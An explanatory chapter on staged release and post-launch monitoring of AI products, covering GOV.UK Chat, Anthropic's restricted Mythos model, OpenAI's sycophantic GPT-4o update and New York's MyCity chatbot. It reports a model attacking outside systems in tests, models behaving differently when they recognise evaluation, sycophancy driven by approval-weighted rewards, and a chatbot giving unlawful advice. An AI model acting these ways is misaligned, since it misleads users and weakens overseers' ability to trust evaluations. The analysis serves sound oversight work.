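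On 14 May 2026, the Government Digital Service (GDS) opened the chatbot to users of the GOV.UK app. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) says that careful testing had given GDS the confidence to make the chatbot more widely available, and its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says that the tests provided clear evidence that the chatbot saves people time. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users that week and that they have to opt in to use the chatbot.

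Even at 90% accuracy, a product with many users will give many inaccurate answers. People in the public pilots asked an average of 2.6 questions each. If one in ten of the app's registered users opted in and asked questions at the same rate, they would ask about 146,000 questions and get nearly 15,000 inaccurate answers. Some would be harmless omissions, but others could cause someone to lose a benefit or be fined.

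Whether 90% was good enough to launch depends partly on what people would otherwise do. Many would search the government's 80,000 pages of guidance themselves and might misread a rule or give up. To find out whether the chatbot does better, GDS could give two similar groups the same questions, let only one group use the chatbot, and count how many in each group reach the right answer.

GDS kept changing the product after the launch. In August it still called the chatbot experimental. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes how user research shaped the mobile version. A website pilot could not have shown how well the chatbot works on a small screen.

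### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

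On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had first restricted such a model to certain users, then released one to the public with limits on its uses.

This release had a different purpose from the pilots in Utah and Britain. The early stage gave defenders about two months to repair software before the public had access to a comparable model. Anthropic could learn little from it about how often the public would try to misuse the model, because the selected organisations wanted to protect their own systems. Anthropic needed people to attack Fable 5's safeguards to find out whether those safeguards would hold.

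Anthropic has since made the division between users permanent. In November 2026 it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Choosing trustworthy users reduces deliberate misuse, but it doesn't control what an AI agent does on its own. When Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during tests in the summer of 2026, the people running it were professional testers who meant no harm. Limiting the agent's internet access would have protected the targets better than vetting its users.

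### Why a single test before launch can mislead

A product can change after a one-off evaluation, and so can the facts, as when the invented city raised its income limit. A staged release at least gives the provider several dates to check both again.

Users also behave differently from testers. They leave out facts, misspell the names of benefits and ask about three problems at once. They may also far outnumber testers, which is how Penda Health discovered that its clinical tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at the same time. Amsterdam's live pilot revealed a gap between women and men after the city had corrected a different bias on past applications.

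A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, each time a newer model misbehaved, it had first said it believed the setting was simulated. It might act more carefully with a real target, in which case the test would exaggerate the danger. A model could also behave well because it expects to be graded, which would make it look safer than it is.

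A staged release should give a better picture of a model's ordinary behaviour than a test does, because requests from real users lack many of the clues that identify a test. A model can still mistake real use for a test. Mythos 5, for example, kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated while it was attacking real systems.

A provider still needs to test a product before launch to decide whether even 100 people should use it. Testing at this stage exposes no users to harm, and red teamers can try attacks that might not occur in months of ordinary use. Nolla's medical adviser says the company tested more than 10,000 cases before its first patient in Utah.

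### When one failure is too many

Staging works by letting a few failures happen and learning from them, which is unacceptable if a single failure could kill many people. Suppose a product causes a disaster in one out of 10 million conversations. If the provider releases it to 1% of users for a month, with 100,000 conversations a day, there is about a 26% chance of a disaster during that stage, and the stage would then have failed to prevent the harm. More likely, no disaster happens and the provider may move to full release, where there would be an average of one a day.

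For such failures, a provider has to rely on tests in isolated environments, restrict what the product may do, or have a person approve each action before it takes effect. A staged release can still include such approval. When a physician stops a dangerous prescription, the provider learns about the failure and the patient never takes the drug. But this works only if the physician recognises the danger in time, and the protection weakens if a later stage replaces approval with checks after the action has taken effect.

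Utah's AI office says it is less willing to test uses whose possible harms are greater and harder to undo. It has so far kept controlled substances and emergency care out of its prescribing pilots. Excluding these uses is a better way to handle severe risks than admitting only a few patients at first, because a small pilot doesn't reduce the harm to a patient who is injured.

A developer also cannot take back a model's weights, or trained parameters, after publishing them. Partnership on AI notes that the developer will in effect be unable to shut down the products others build with them.

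A developer can still use stages before publishing a model's weights, for example by first offering the model only through its own website. This can reveal ordinary errors, but not what people will do once they can retrain the model. OpenAI tried to anticipate this with its retraining experiments on gpt-oss, but if someone later finds a more effective method, OpenAI can change only its next release.

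## Learning from use after release

A provider keeps learning about a product after its full release, when anyone can use it. Users then produce far more evidence than any test, but most of it reflects what they notice and like, and a product can harm people in ways they don't notice or even in ways they enjoy.

### Where the evidence comes from

| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
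|---|---|---|
| Ratings, such as thumbs up or down | Answers people dislike | Errors users can't recognise, and harmful answers they enjoy |
| Complaints | Faults nobody thought to test for | People who give up, or don't know that anything went wrong |
| Comparison of two versions on live users | Which version people prefer or use more | Rare harms, slow harms and harm to people other than the user |
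| Privacy-preserving analysis of conversations | How often a known problem occurs | Problems nobody has searched for, and what people do afterwards |
| Incident reports | How a serious harm came about | Harms nobody connects to the product |
| Press coverage | Faults the provider overlooked or played down | How common a fault is, and faults too dull to make news |

Few users rate a chatbot's answers. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which answered questions about city rules and services, received more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but only 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. These figures come from the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The agency that ran the chatbot put negative feedback at about 2% of all responses, which counts every unrated answer as satisfactory. Of the ratings themselves, 71% were negative,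 but that is probably too high for users as a whole, because annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating. The ratings alone are consistent with a true figure anywhere from 2% to 99%. The agency could have narrowed that range by asking a random sample of users for a rating, provided most of them replied.

High ratings can mislead too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users' conversations with Claude that had the potential to disempower them, for instance by distorting their view of reality, got a larger share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so it isn't clear which answers people liked, or whether they would have liked franker ones just as much.

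In a live comparison, often called an A/B test, the provider gives a small group of users a new version and compares their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one. If the provider assigns users at random, this is the best way to find out what a change caused. But averages hide rare harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania (cited in Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). A test with 100,000 people would include about 70 such users, and even if the new version made all 70 worse, the average rating would hardly change.

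Providers can also have software sort conversations so that staff don't have to read them. Anthropic sampled a million conversations for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) and picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. A model then graded Claude's answers for sycophancy, or excessive agreement and praise. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations but 25% of those about relationships, and the rate doubled when users argued with Claude.

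Anthropic wrote fictional relationship conversations that followed these patterns and used them to train its next models. It then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships roughly half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic acknowledges that much else had changed between the models, so the new training may not explain all of the drop. Transcripts also can't show whether anyone left a partner because of Claude's advice.

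Such an analysis finds only what someone has decided to look for. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how common such crises are or whether the chatbot caused each one, but they gave OpenAI a good reason to start counting how often such crises occur.

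### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most people in ChatGPT. Engineers made many versions and kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. In live comparisons, users preferred the answers from one of these, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Its results on offline tests, which use a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good too.

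Experienced staff also talk to each new model at length before launch to judge its manner, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of its testers' unease, and it chose to release it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that this was "the wrong call".

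Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss it.

OpenAI began the update on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

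#### How users' approval helped cause the problem

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation published that week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second account, published on 2 May, explains that during this kind of training, a model writes answers and receives a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and well liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

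A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward has two parts, and w is the weight on approval:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval.

Someone asks about a poor business idea. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The overall score gives approval a weight of w and quality a weight of 1 − w. If w is 0.1, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. The flattering answer scores higher once w is above one third. At 0.4, for example, it scores 0.72 to the frank answer's 0.68.

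Collecting ten times as many ratings would not help, because it would only make the two approval scores more precise. The live comparison could not reveal the mistake either, because it also mainly measured whether people liked the model. When a check uses the same measure as the training, behavior that the training has exaggerated will tend to pass.

Frequent use is a doubtful sign of success, because a version of a chatbot that people return to more often isn't necessarily better for them. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely people may use chatbots more.

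Written complaints exposed the problem within two days because they described what was wrong. They came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and neither of the company's accounts of the episode includes figures showing that most people disliked the update. OpenAI was still right to withdraw it, because a chatbot shouldn't encourage rash decisions even if most people enjoy the encouragement.

#### Whether the promised changes lasted

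OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch reviews and announced six broader changes:

| Announced change | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Let bad behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement | Hard to check, because a cancelled update leaves no public trace |
| Add a test phase before some launches for users who opt in | Not established |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Hard to check from outside |
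| Improve offline tests and live comparisons | OpenAI measured sycophancy both ways for GPT-5 |
| Test better whether models follow its written rules | OpenAI released tests covering many of the rules in 2026 |
| Announce even subtle updates and their known limitations | Release notes give reasons for several later changes to the rules |

The clearest progress on sycophancy came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 0.145 on an offline sycophancy test and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early live comparisons, sycophantic answers were 69% rarer among free users and 75% rarer among paying users. The live result is more convincing than the offline one because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training.

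That improvement required retraining. OpenAI had also changed GPT-4o's instructions in the spring, but it acknowledges that instructions affect a model less than training does. Experts told Fortune (2025) at the time that there was no easy fix and that developers would have to change how they train models.

The withdrawal in April was also incomplete. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced", but it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. It didn't introduce a new default model until August.

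The commercial pressure that had favoured the flattering version continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Such a target again rewards whatever brings people back, though it doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its standards. According to TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, some users find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever. The reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise, but they are too few to settle the matter.

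### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 as a public trial for business owners. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024, journalists from The Markup and THE CITY asked it basic questions. It told them that employers could take workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and so is the third except in rare circumstances.

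Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) describes the first changes. The city labelled the chatbot a "beta product" more prominently and told visitors not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. But when a journalist asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

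A city spokesperson told Engadget (2024) that the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers and that users' feedback would help improve it. The mayor's chief adviser compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an early online map service that made mistakes at first and got better. The comparison is weak because a driver soon notices a wrong turn, while a shopkeeper who follows bad legal advice may not find out until an inspector arrives.

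The city later improved some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would accept, and made visitors agree to its limitations. In March 2025, before the trial had ended, it extended the chatbot to government services in general. The New York City Comptroller, who audits city agencies, found that the chatbot was now failing to answer questions it was supposed to cover. It replied that it had no information on rubbish collection or business licences, and it left 23 questions unanswered in the agency's own sample of 48 that it should have answered. Small differences in wording, such as "kid 5 year old" instead of "5 year old kid", could decide whether someone got help, which may put people still learning English at a disadvantage.

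The agency insisted that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors recalculated the rate from the number of questions people had asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. They recommended structured red teaming. The agency replied that it already did this, but its evidence was a one-page summary of a 2023 test. It also had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta, so the city would never have had to decide whether the chatbot was good enough.

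The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, made that decision in January 2026 while looking for ways to close a budget gap. He called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the journalists' reports, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February. It had been online for well over two years, including 22 months after the first report of unlawful advice.

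OpenAI withdrew its update within days partly because it had an earlier version to restore. New York had no better chatbot to go back to, but it could have sent people to its regular website at any time, as it eventually did.

### Learning in public and learning in private

Public learning means publishing what went wrong so that others can use it. OpenAI's second account of the April update is a good example because it identifies the training signal, the missing test and the decision to overrule the testers. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Any company that trains a model on users' ratings can now check for the same problem before launch. The account would be more useful if OpenAI had also disclosed how much weight it gave the ratings and how many people took part in the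 live comparison.

Learning inside a company can be faster and can draw on private conversations, but outsiders don't benefit from it and the company may forget what it learned. In 2020 OpenAI's staff examined Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to let people create AI friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how OpenAI's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Her colleagues debated the risks of AI companionship in memos and chat messages. Five years later OpenAI still wasn't searching ChatGPT conversations for signs of distress. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

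MyCity's agency also did not publish its internal reports from summer 2025, which listed faults by priority and could have helped other cities planning a chatbot. The public learned of them through the Comptroller's audit.

Companies can explain how they measured a problem without revealing users' conversations or a working attack. Georgetown Law criticised OpenAI for publishing figures on users' mental health without describing in detail how it identified the problematic conversations. Without that detail, another company can't repeat the measurement on its own product.

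Publishing a lesson doesn't guarantee that anyone will apply it. A researcher identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, four years before OpenAI launched one without testing for sycophancy.

### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its practice of iterative release "iterative deployment", and argues that no company can predict every problem and that real use helps to reveal subtle ones, such as a change in tone. People's habits also change. By spring 2025 many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, so tests designed in 2024 could easily have neglected such conversations. A company that runs the model on its own computers can also replace a bad version for everyone within a day or so. Supporters can add that delay leaves people without a useful tool while its developers look for faults that may appear only in use.

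The April update is weaker support for this argument than it seems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but some of OpenAI's own testers had already sensed the problem without them. OpenAI needed the public outcry to take its testers' concerns seriously.

The main objection to learning from use after release is that it tests products on people who have not agreed to it. The provider gets the data and the income, while users bear much of the harm. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called New York City's decision to leave its MyCity chatbot online "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, and objected that the city was releasing unproven software without oversight. OpenAI had not announced its April update, because it expected the change to be subtle.

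One reply is to ask for consent, as the GOV.UK app does by letting people choose whether to join its chatbot trial. Consent means more when people can practically refuse. In October 2026 New York City proposed a rule that would make businesses disclose automated customer service and let customers talk to a person instead (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). But a waiter whose employer follows a chatbot's advice to keep his tips never consented, and someone who is losing touch with reality may not be able to weigh the risk.

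Providers can also limit how many people a new version reaches. OpenAI first tried its April update on a small group, but it measured users' approval, so the trial only made the company more confident in the update. Restricting the subjects a product covers can work better. MyCity could have helped people find the right licence form and sent every question about wages or tenancy to the official page.

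Compensation would move some of the cost back to the provider. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. By November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Lawsuits are slow, it is hard to prove what a chatbot contributed to a death, and payment cannot undo the loss. Compensation works better for smaller losses. A city could promise to cancel the fine of any business owner who was fined for following its chatbot's advice and had saved the conversation. This would cost the city little if the advice were good, and the city would learn of an error from each claim.

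Lawmakers can also require providers to report serious harm. Utah requires this within 24 hours in its prescribing pilots. A regulator that receives such reports from many companies may notice a pattern that no single company could see. But a duty to report only known incidents gives a company a reason not to look for others. In early 2025 OpenAI could have reported the strange emails its executives were receiving, but not the far larger number of troubling conversations it had never searched for. A reporting duty must therefore also specify which harms the provider has to monitor.
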